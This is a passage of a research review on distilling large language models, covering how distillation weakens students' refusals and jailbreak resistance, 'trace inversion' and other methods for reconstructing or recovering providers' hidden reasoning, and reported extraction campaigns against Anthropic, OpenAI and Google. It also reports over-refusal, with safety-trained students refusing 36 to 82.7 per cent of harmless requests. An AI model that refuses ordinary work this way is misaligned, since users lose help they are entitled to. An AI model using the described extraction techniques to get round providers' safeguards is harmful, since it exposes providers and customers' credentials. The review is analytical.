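Including safe replies in the training data doesn't guarantee a safe student. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes students that still gave harmful answers after training on safe responses from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers attributed this to the reasoning in those responses, which sometimes failed to identify the danger, supplied harmful details such as the components of a poison, or wavered before refusing. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention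 Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports an attempt to use OpenAI's o1-mini to teach students to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The training made students less safe, even though jailbreaks worked on the teacher only 3.1% of the time.

A student can also learn the words of a refusal before it learns to refuse. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) uses on-policy distillation to pass on safety training. When asked for tools that collect email addresses, a partly trained student in the paper said "I'm sorry" and then offered information about such tools.

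Deliberately transferring safety training can work to some extent, even between model families. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that one of DeepSeek's R1-distilled students became 25.3% safer after training on safety data from Qwen3-8B, but its reasoning got worse. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found, across a range of teachers and students, that students taught to reason about safety remained less safe than their teachers. It attributes much of the remaining unsafe behaviour to the model the student started from.

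### Damage to the student's own safety training

Distillation can also weaken refusals that the student already had, even if the training data is harmless. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found this in several model families, but it used LoRA and ordinary instructions, not reasoning data.

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed figures for reasoning models. It compares DeepSeek's six distilled students with the instruction-following versions of the same models on a Chinese safety benchmark. One part of the benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model recognises risky content, and the other contains risky questions that the model should refuse. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the instruction-following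 version first and the distilled student second.

| Student | Recognises risky content | Refuses risky questions | Gives harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 51.5 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 70.0 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 69.2 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
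| Qwen, 32 billion | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 87.4 → 82.6 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation harms safety, but their results are mixed. Four of the six students recognised risky content less well, and all six got worse at recognising discrimination. But refusal rates hardly changed, and four students gave fewer harmful replies than their counterparts.

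The comparison also isn't a before-and-after test for five of the six students. Zhang and colleagues treat the instruction-following versions as the students' starting points, but according to DeepSeek, those five started from base models, so they had no such safety training to lose. Only the 70-billion-parameter student started from an instruction-following version. After distillation, it recognised risky content less well, but it refused slightly more often and gave half as many harmful replies.

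*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger drop. The share of adversarial prompts that failed to draw out harmful answers fell from 80% for instruction-following models to 20% for distilled ones. A model can refuse a plain question and still answer a cleverly worded one, which may explain part of the difference. If the distilled models were DeepSeek's, most of them have the same problem with starting points.

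Some of the damage may not be specific to safety. In the same audit, models fine-tuned on reasoning traces scored 41.9% for toxicity, up from 17.7%, but refused 82.7% of harmless questions about ethics, up from 0.5%. They had become worse at judging when to refuse, rather than simply more willing to help.

When distilled students do refuse, their refusals may be shallow. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that whether DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student refuses depends largely on the first sentence of its reasoning trace, while in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the decision develops over the course of the reasoning. The researchers suggest that distillation may teach a student to imitate deliberation without making much use of it. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation is the cause.

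Tests of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 are also poor evidence about models distilled from Claude or GPT, because DeepSeek-R1 itself had weak safeguards. Zhang and colleagues cite a test by Cisco's Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania in which all 50 harmful prompts succeeded against it. A better test would use only coding and mathematics questions to distil a teacher that reliably refuses harmful requests into a student with its own safety training, and would measure the student's refusals before and after distillation.

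### Safeguards the developer leaves out

Developers can train a student model to refuse harmful requests after distillation. Zhang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1 and its six students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with reasoning. Refusal rates rose by 18.4 percentage points, and reasoning scores didn't drop noticeably. So if a finished model lacks safeguards, the reason may be its developer's priorities more than any effect of distillation.

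Safety training can make a model refuse more harmless requests, which gives a developer a reason to skip it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and two versions of it that other researchers had trained for safety. The original refused 1.6% of harmless requests, and the safety-trained versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%.

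Anthropic adds that the danger multiplies if a competitor releases its student openly, because the student's abilities then spread beyond any government's control. The same is true of an open-weight model trained without a teacher. Distillation makes the problem worse to the extent that it gives the student dangerous abilities it would otherwise lack.

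## Reconstructing reasoning that the provider hides

A competitor that receives only answers and summaries can write the missing reasoning traces itself and train a student on them. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) calls this trace inversion. Students usually learn more from the invented traces than from answers or summaries, but it is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the hidden model.

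### How trace inversion works

Zhang and colleagues assume that the competitor can query the teacher like any other customer. It sees the answer and sometimes a summary, but never the trace, the weights or the token probabilities. It can also read the full traces of a surrogate, a reasoning model that is usually much weaker than the teacher. The competitor only wants a better student, so the traces it invents don't have to match the teacher's.

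In the first stage, the competitor puts questions to the surrogate and saves the traces and answers. Another model shortens each trace into a summary that imitates the style of the teacher's summaries. The competitor then trains an inversion model to go the other way, from the question $x$, the summary $b$ and the answer $y$ to the surrogate's trace $t_1, \dots, t_n$, by minimising

$$L_{\text{inv}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_I(t_k \mid x, b, y, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}).$$

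This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, except that the model receives the answer before it generates the reasoning. Leaving out $b$ gives an inversion model for services that show no summary.

In the second stage, the competitor sends new questions to the teacher, and the inversion model writes a trace for each reply. In the third, the student learns to produce the invented trace and the teacher's answer from the question alone.

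Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 questions for the surrogate and another 10,000 for the teacher, and built their inversion models from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their two surrogates were DeepSeek-R1 and the much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from it. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two teachers, because its real traces are available for comparison. The other teacher was GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model with hidden reasoning, whose 10,000 replies cost $173.

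One question is to find the $k$ that makes $k\vec{a} + \vec{b}$ parallel to $\vec{a} - 3\vec{b}$, where $\vec{a} = (1, 2)$ and $\vec{b} = (-3, 2)$. GPT-5.4 mini's answer sets up two equations and finds $k = -1/3$. The inversion model's trace restates the question, works through the proportions and then discusses whether a negative multiple is allowed. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-5.4 mini's own reasoning included that last step.

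### How close the invented traces come

With DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, Zhang and colleagues could compare invented traces with real ones. They measured token overlap, which combines the share $P$ of the invented trace's tokens that also occur in the real one with the share $R$ of the real trace's tokens that also occur in the invented one:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

The table multiplies this by 100.

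| Source of the trace | Average length (tokens) | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 itself | 6,131 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted but not trained for the task | 979 | 35.4 |
| Inversion model, weak surrogate, no summary | 5,434 | 49.0 |
| Inversion model, weak surrogate, with summary | 4,972 | 52.8 |
| Inversion model, DeepSeek-R1 as surrogate, with summary | 5,767 | 64.4 |

With summaries and the weak surrogate, the invented traces were 81% as long as the real ones and scored 52.8. Neither number measures how much of the reasoning they recovered. Any two solutions to the same problem share numbers, symbols and common words, and the untrained model scored 35.4 with traces only a sixth as long as the real ones.

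The weak surrogate was itself distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the traces the inversion model learned from already had much of the teacher's length and style. A surrogate unrelated to the teacher would probably give a lower score.

### What students gain

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five kinds of text: the teacher's answers alone, the teacher's summaries and answers, the surrogate's traces and answers, invented traces with the teacher's answers, and the teacher's real traces, available only for DeepSeek-R1. The table shows accuracy in per cent with GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher. JEEBench consists of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

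| Training text | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 13.0 | 27.6 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Weak surrogate's traces and answers | 63.2 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 11.3 |
| Invented traces, weak surrogate | 73.2 | 48.3 | 31.6 | 16.8 |
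| DeepSeek-R1's traces and answers | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |
| Invented traces, DeepSeek-R1 as surrogate | 76.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 19.9 |

Llama scored 52.4% on MATH500 after training on invented traces and 16.4% after training on summaries and answers. That 36-point gap overstates the benefit of trace inversion, because training on summaries made the student worse. Compared with the original Llama, the gain from invented traces is 10 points.

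The experiment with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher shows how much a student loses without the real traces. Traces invented using the weak surrogate and summaries raised Llama's MATH500 score from 42.1% to 50.2%, while real traces raised it to 59.6%. Qwen's JEEBench score rose from 28.3% to 36.3% with invented traces and to 43.7% with real ones. In both cases, invented traces gave about half the gain of real ones. These scores are from right after fine-tuning, and later reinforcement learning might narrow the gap.

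Llama's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, fell from 13.1% to 8.8% with invented traces and to 9.8% with real ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was too mathematical in style.

### Why bare answers can make a student worse

Qwen's MATH500 score fell from 71.2% to 61.0% after training on DeepSeek-R1's answers, even though DeepSeek-R1 is far better at mathematics. Zhang and colleagues point out that Qwen seems to have already been trained heavily on this kind of problem, so further training can easily disrupt its existing abilities. Qwen may also have learned to answer without working through the problem, as Griot and colleagues' answer-only students did.

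*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai et al., 2026) reports a larger drop in the same student. Training on answers from Qwen3-14B lowered its MATH500 score from 71.0% to 25.5%, but its coding score rose from 15.8% to 17.6%. The student had probably stopped working through mathematics problems, since it evidently hadn't become less capable overall.

Some of the damage may come from format. After training on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers, Qwen scored 1.6% on JEEBench, where guessing would score higher because many of the questions are multiple choice. The summaries also contain a lot of commentary and little mathematics. The one for the vector problem includes the sentence "I want to make sure each step is clear and makes sense." A student that imitates this learns to announce steps without carrying them out.

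Training on fuller visible text doesn't cause this damage. In *Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026), student models improved on every test after training on teacher models' explanations of their answers, though sometimes by only about a point. A provider that hides its model's reasoning traces but shows full worked solutions still supplies useful training data.

### How much comes from the teacher

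A competitor that has DeepSeek-R1 as its surrogate has little need for GPT-5.4 mini. Llama scored 59.6% on MATH500 after training on DeepSeek-R1's own traces, compared with 52.4% after training on traces invented from GPT-5.4 mini's replies. Qwen did somewhat better with the invented traces on MATH500 and equally well with both on JEEBench. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.4 mini are about equally good at these problems, so using GPT-5.4 mini's replies added little.

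The weak surrogate is a better test. Qwen scored 10 to 12 points higher with invented traces than with the surrogate's own, so the teacher's replies clearly improved the training text. But most of that difference arose because the surrogate's own traces made Qwen worse than it was before training. Compared with the untrained students, the invented traces added 2.0 and 3.3 points for Qwen and 6.2 and 0.2 for Llama.

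Probability theory gives a reason to expect a limited contribution. If an inversion model learned perfectly from the surrogate, it would write a trace $t$ with probability

$$p(t \mid x, y) = \frac{p(t \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, t)}{p(y \mid x)},$$

where every term on the right describes the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate solves a problem by a faulty method 80% of the time and gets 12, and by a sound method 20% of the time and gets 15. Given the teacher's answer of 15, the inversion model always writes the sound method. The teacher has selected a line of reasoning that the surrogate could already produce. An answer key would have done the same, so a useful control would be a student trained only on the surrogate's correct traces.

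A worked solution or a summary narrows down the possible reasoning more than a numerical answer does. When Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the surrogate and left GPT-5.4 mini's summaries out of the inversion model's input, Llama's MATH500 score fell from 52.4% to 47.2% and Qwen's from 76.0% to 71.8%. The summaries were therefore of much help to the inversion model, although they did severe harm to students trained on them directly.

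### When an invented trace teaches better than the real one

With DeepSeek-R1 as both surrogate and teacher and no summaries, Llama scored 62.0% on MATH500 after training on invented traces and 59.6% after training on real ones. Qwen scored 74.1% and 72.2%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gaps to dead ends in the real traces, which an inversion model can avoid because it knows the answer. The evidence for this is weak, since both gaps are smaller than their standard errors of about 3 points, and Qwen did 10 points better on JEEBench with real traces. One of the invented traces in the paper also contains plenty of hesitation, such as "Wait, but maybe not."

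Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, found larger gaps. They trained one reconstruction model to work with any teacher. For each question and answer, they paired the real trace with traces that other models had invented to fit the same answer, and trained the reconstruction model to prefer the real one. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student did better when trained on the reconstructions than on real traces in 10 of 12 comparisons on mathematics and science. For example, it scored 15.0% on MATH500 before training, 23.0% after training on a DeepSeek model's real traces, and 33.2% after training on traces reconstructed from that model's answers.

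Four of those comparisons are uninformative because they use a multiple-choice science test on which every student scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The reconstructions still did better in six of the eight mathematics comparisons. But the student is very small, and Li, Yue and colleagues found that students of this size learn better from short, simple solutions than from long traces. Reconstructions by a 4-billion-parameter model may be easier for the student to learn from. Wang's rewritten traces, which beat the supplied ones in coding, may have had the same advantage.

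Showing a model the answer can also make the reasoning it writes worse for training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B write reasoning for 935 mathematics problems, kept only traces that reached the correct answer, and trained the same model on them. When the model had written the traces without seeing the answers, its MATH500 score stayed at 95%. When it had been shown each answer and had written reasoning to reach it, the score fell to 78.9%. On AIME problems the gap was 27 points.

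The instruction caused most of the harm. The trained student scored 90.7% when the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive the result first, and 93.7% and 94.3% with two more neutral instructions. Traces written to justify an answer stated it within the first fifth of the text 47% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. The student learned to state answers early too, even when it wasn't given one, and it failed to finish 7.4% of problems, up from 0.4%.

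*Stepwise-Querying* gives an example of how such reasoning goes wrong. For $\sqrt{(x-1)^2} = 2$, a model asked to explain the answer $x = 3$ can confirm by substitution that it works and miss the other solution, $x = -1$.

Trace inversion avoids part of this problem. The surrogate wrote its traces without being given the answers, so an inversion model trained on them learns to write as if it were still searching. A model that is only prompted to justify an answer hasn't had that training. This would explain why Shen and colleagues got better students on average from trace inversion than from prompting much larger models for traces. But Wang found that trace inversion often produced traces that restated the answer instead of deriving it.

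### Trace inversion in other hands

Four other groups have run trace inversion as a baseline for their own methods, with very different results. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three of them. Lu et al. and Yu et al. trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Shen et al. trained their 1.5-billion-parameter student.

| Researchers | Teacher | Test | Before training | Trace inversion | Teacher's own reasoning |
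|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | MATH500 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 70.3 |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | LiveCodeBench | 15.8 | 2.6 | 14.7 |
| Yu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MATH500 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 75.3 |
| Yu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | LiveCodeBench | 29.1 | 39.5 | 36.9 |
| Shen and colleagues | DeepSeek | MATH500 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 23.0 |

Trace inversion did worst in the fourth result, where Wang applied it to coding answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The student scored 3.7% on HumanEval+ and 6.6% on MBPP+. It had scored 22.0% and 42.6% partway through training, before it began to repeat itself endlessly. When Wang used his own method to invent traces for the same answers, the student scored 59.2% and 60.1%. So the traces caused the failure, and a competitor that has only the answers can do well if it has a better way of writing traces.

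The poor results may understate what trace inversion can do, because researchers have little reason to tune a baseline they hope to beat. But Yu and colleagues had the same motive and still got good results, even in coding. In all 16 of their combinations of teacher, student and test, trace inversion did slightly better than reasoning the teacher wrote out on request, which isn't necessarily the same as its hidden trace. The method's results evidently depend heavily on details that differ between these studies.

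In their own method, Yu and colleagues prompt the teacher to justify each step of a short solution separately, then train the student on the assembled explanations. This raised Qwen's MATH500 score to 79.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the teacher, and it beat trace inversion in 15 of the 16 combinations. The method takes several queries per question, but all the new reasoning comes from the teacher, without using the hidden trace.

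### Models that write out their reasoning

A June 2026 study by Lu and colleagues measured how far prompting alone can get a model to put its reasoning in the visible reply. They used mainly open-weight models so they could compare the visible text with the actual trace. Their similarity score is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and identical texts score 1.

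For Qwen3-14B, the visible reasoning scored 0.62 against the trace from the same run, while simply asking the model to repeat its reasoning scored 0.14. The visible reasoning scored only 0.32 against the trace the model writes for the same question under normal conditions, so the prompting had changed how the model reasoned as well as what it showed. Models also differed widely, with Gemma-4-31B scoring 0.36 on this second comparison and Qwen3-235B only 0.09.

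The visible reasoning was good training data for some tests and poor for others. Training on it raised the student's MATH500 score from 71.0% to 72.4%, while training on the real traces lowered the score to 70.3%. On JEEBench's mathematics questions, the visible reasoning raised the student's score from 32.2% to 33.5%, while the real traces raised it to 48.5%.

An appendix reports a test on a closed model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen student model rose from 77.9% to 81.9% on MATH500 and from 41.0% to 56.6% on the JEEBench mathematics questions. Only Google could check how closely the reconstructed reasoning resembles Gemini's hidden reasoning.

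### Recovering the hidden text

In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues reported that they had recovered hidden reasoning from models at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They exploited a weakness in how the providers handled the encrypted copies of reasoning that customers send back with each message. They told the providers before publishing, and afterwards could no longer recover the reasoning.

Nobody outside the providers has the original traces, so the researchers compared the length of the recovered text with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had billed. The two were usually close across 120 programming problems. This rules out the simplest failure, recovering only a summary, because a summary would have been much shorter. The recovered text could still be a paraphrase or contain wrong words, and the researchers say they can't guarantee an exact copy.

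The researchers found stronger evidence when they recovered text from 315,320 encrypted blocks that developers had published, mostly without knowing what was in them. The text contained 182 passwords, keys and other credentials and 367 pieces of personal information, some of which didn't appear in the user's messages. A model making up plausible reasoning could invent something that looks like a key, but it couldn't guess a real one.

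The researchers showed what a competitor could have collected, but they didn't measure how much it would have gained, because they didn't train a student on the recovered traces. Another method still worked after this one stopped working, since Luo and colleagues later elicited their text from GPT-6 Astra.

### A faithful copy or a useful substitute

An answer leaves out most of the reasoning that led to it. If a teacher model tried induction, abandoned it and then found a proof by contradiction, its visible solution may contain only that proof. An inversion model can generate a false start, but it cannot infer that the real one was induction.

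An answer's wording reveals a little about how the model that wrote it reasons. Shen and colleagues showed a judge model a teacher's real trace and two reconstructions, one based on that teacher's answer and the other on a different model's answer with the same final result. The judge found the reconstruction from the teacher's own answer closer to the real trace 57% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This also worked for a family of models that the reconstruction model hadn't trained on.

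Even text that a model writes itself may not be a copy of its reasoning on that occasion. Lu and colleagues had models answer the same question several times and compared each piece of visible reasoning with the hidden traces from all the runs. For Qwen3-14B, the similarity was 0.197 within a run and 0.181 between runs. The visible text mostly reflected how the model tends to approach the question. (Both scores are far below the 0.62 in the main test, for reasons the study doesn't explain.)

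An invented trace can also look real. Wang asked GPT-6.1 Sol how likely various traces were to be genuine work by a Qwen model. Its estimates averaged 0.66 for genuine traces and 0.82 for the best of each four invented ones.

This may not matter much for training a student on school and competition mathematics. The weak surrogate in Zhang and colleagues' experiments already solves 81% of MATH500, so the inversion model had plenty of sound reasoning to imitate. The real trace should be more useful on problems that neither the surrogate nor the inversion model can solve, because a small model would have to fill in steps it can't work out and might write something fluent but wrong. None of these studies tested problems at the limit of a frontier model's ability, where a competitor would most want help.

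Anyone who wants to know what the teacher did needs a faithful copy of its reasoning. Recovered text can show that a model considered cheating on a task or used a customer's password, but a trace invented from the answer can't, even if it trains a student well.

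## Reported extraction campaigns and what rivals gained

American AI companies and the US government accuse Chinese competitors of having distilled American models without permission since at least late 2024. In January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's model to train its own (Nolan, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, 2025). Detailed figures came in 2026, mostly from Anthropic.

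### Anthropic's accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

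Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The table combines the two accounts, and all its counts are minimums. "Agentic" work means tasks in which a model takes many steps and uses tools.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Main purpose, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
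| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | 400,000 | Redoing its own users' sessions with Claude |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | Reasoning traces for coding and other long tasks |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | Reasoning traces, answering its own customers |
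| Zhipu | 17 days, June–July 2026 | 3.4 million | Collecting and cleaning reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | 12.1 million | Reasoning traces, answering its own customers |

An exchange is not the same as a training example. In most of its exchanges, Zhipu had Claude clean up text that Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

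The counts also leave out text that competitors got elsewhere. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect the exchanges that passed through the service.

The companies also obtained different kinds of reasoning. Alibaba had Claude write out its reasoning in the visible reply. Lu and colleagues found that, in open-weight models, reasoning written this way can differ a lot from the trace a model normally writes. Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited a weakness in the handling of encrypted reasoning to recover the actual traces. Anthropic doesn't report how many traces anyone recovered, but it says one unnamed company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning, and the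 vast majority failed.

In February, Anthropic supported its attributions with IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Such evidence can identify a company, especially when several signs agree, but Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it.

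Anthropic says that Alibaba used the traces to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it is unclear how Anthropic knows this, since a provider can't normally observe a competitor's training. It may have seen some of these companies' training work because they also used Claude for programming. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation software and monitor training runs. Anthropic doesn't say whether its claim about Qwen comes from similar evidence.

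In June, Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between April 22 and June 5. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two figures can't be added. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, counts 44.8 million exchanges by four companies. Its count combines the February total with the June figure for Alibaba, but leaves out everything Anthropic reported in September.

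### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models. The operators got the models to reproduce the reasoning without breaking OpenAI's encryption or gaining access to stored conversations. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI first saw a low level of activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25, it saw 16,000 prompts fitting the pattern from 4,000 users. There were 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign.

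OpenAI says people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of this activity, but it isn't sure all of the activity is connected. It gave no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot and told CyberScoop it was withholding further information for security reasons, so its attribution is much weaker than Anthropic's. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of exploiting a similar weakness in Claude during the same summer. This lends OpenAI's claim some support, but the companies exchange information about such campaigns, so the two accusations may not be independent.

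The numbers are tiny beside Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, but a small set of full traces can be valuable. Li, Cao and colleagues raised a student model's score on AIME 2024 by 40 points with only 17,000 examples. However, their student had not previously been trained in long reasoning, whereas Moonshot already had reasoning models. The prompts of July 24 and 25 also came too late to help train Kimi K3, which Moonshot had launched on July 15.

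The two campaigns also differed in how many requests each user or account sent. By OpenAI's figures, users averaged four prompts each over two days. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts, or more than 800 per account.

In February 2026, Google reported an attack that involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare, which is fewer than most of the figures Anthropic published. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. Just Security treats this as corroboration of Anthropic's account. OpenAI has its own records, but it also has the same commercial interest as Anthropic.

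### Government accusations and the replies

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He acknowledged in the memo that the copies don't match the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He was concerned that they come close enough to sell at a lower price.

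In July, a week after Kimi K3 came out, Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property". Fable 5 had become public on July 1, two weeks before Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

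Xian's reply is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built Kimi K3 from Fable 5, because training a model of that size takes far longer than two weeks. It doesn't rule out a last round of fine-tuning on Fable 5's output, which could take days. It also doesn't address the older Claude models that Anthropic says Moonshot had been querying before February. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious than the government and said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

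In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim about Fable 5 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of extracting billions of tokens, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on "significant" data from Fable 5, but they give no evidence that a reader could examine.

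Anthropic's September account doesn't support the claim about Fable 5. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved a model of Fable's class or above. The only company it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave up and switched to weaker models. Anthropic also says the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus. The agencies may have information that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

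The agencies' lists of teacher models have other problems. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither teacher was available until after mid-2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have confused versions or dates. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so using it needn't have been adversarial distillation. The lists are therefore a poor guide to which models were used to train which, though the main accusation may still be true.

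The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to a request for comment on the 151 million exchanges, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Moonshot didn't respond to CyberScoop before the site published its July article on the White House's accusation. Shen quotes AI experts who defended Moonshot, calling the government's claims "political" and "reckless" and pointing to the lack of evidence.

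### From exchanges to training tokens

A rough calculation shows how much training text these campaigns could have produced. If a competitor held $N$ exchanges, each contained $L$ tokens of new text on average, and the competitor kept a share $s$ of them for training, the number of training tokens is

$$T = N \times L \times s.$$

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, applied this kind of estimate to the February figures. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens for the 16.4 million exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax if they kept everything. By comparison, the supervised fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, came to 20 billion tokens. He considers the two companies' data enough to improve a model meaningfully. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect and thought they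 were probably the work of a small team.

The assumed length of an exchange matters a great deal, especially for agentic coding, because a coding agent works in many short steps and each request usually includes everything that came before it. Suppose a session has 50 exchanges and each adds 500 tokens. The exchanges grow from 500 tokens to 25,000 and average 12,750, which is well within Lambert's range. Multiplying that average by 50 gives 637,500 tokens, about 25 times the 25,000 tokens of distinct text in the session. Anthropic doesn't say what counts as one exchange, so the table shows both a low and a high assumption, and both assume that every exchange was kept.

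| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens, at 500 new tokens per exchange | Tokens, at 10,000 new tokens per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (February) | 150,000 | 75 million | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot (February) | 3.4 million | 1.7 billion | 34 billion |
| MiniMax (February) | 13 million | 6.5 billion | 130 billion |
| Alibaba (September) | 151 million | 76 billion | 1.5 trillion |

Even the low estimate for Alibaba is nearly four times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. If Alibaba kept only a tenth of its exchanges, the range would fall to 7.6 to 151 billion tokens. DeepSeek's February figure is small on any of these assumptions, but its later campaign averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day in July, enough to pass the earlier total every few hours. An unknown share of the July exchanges was customer traffic.

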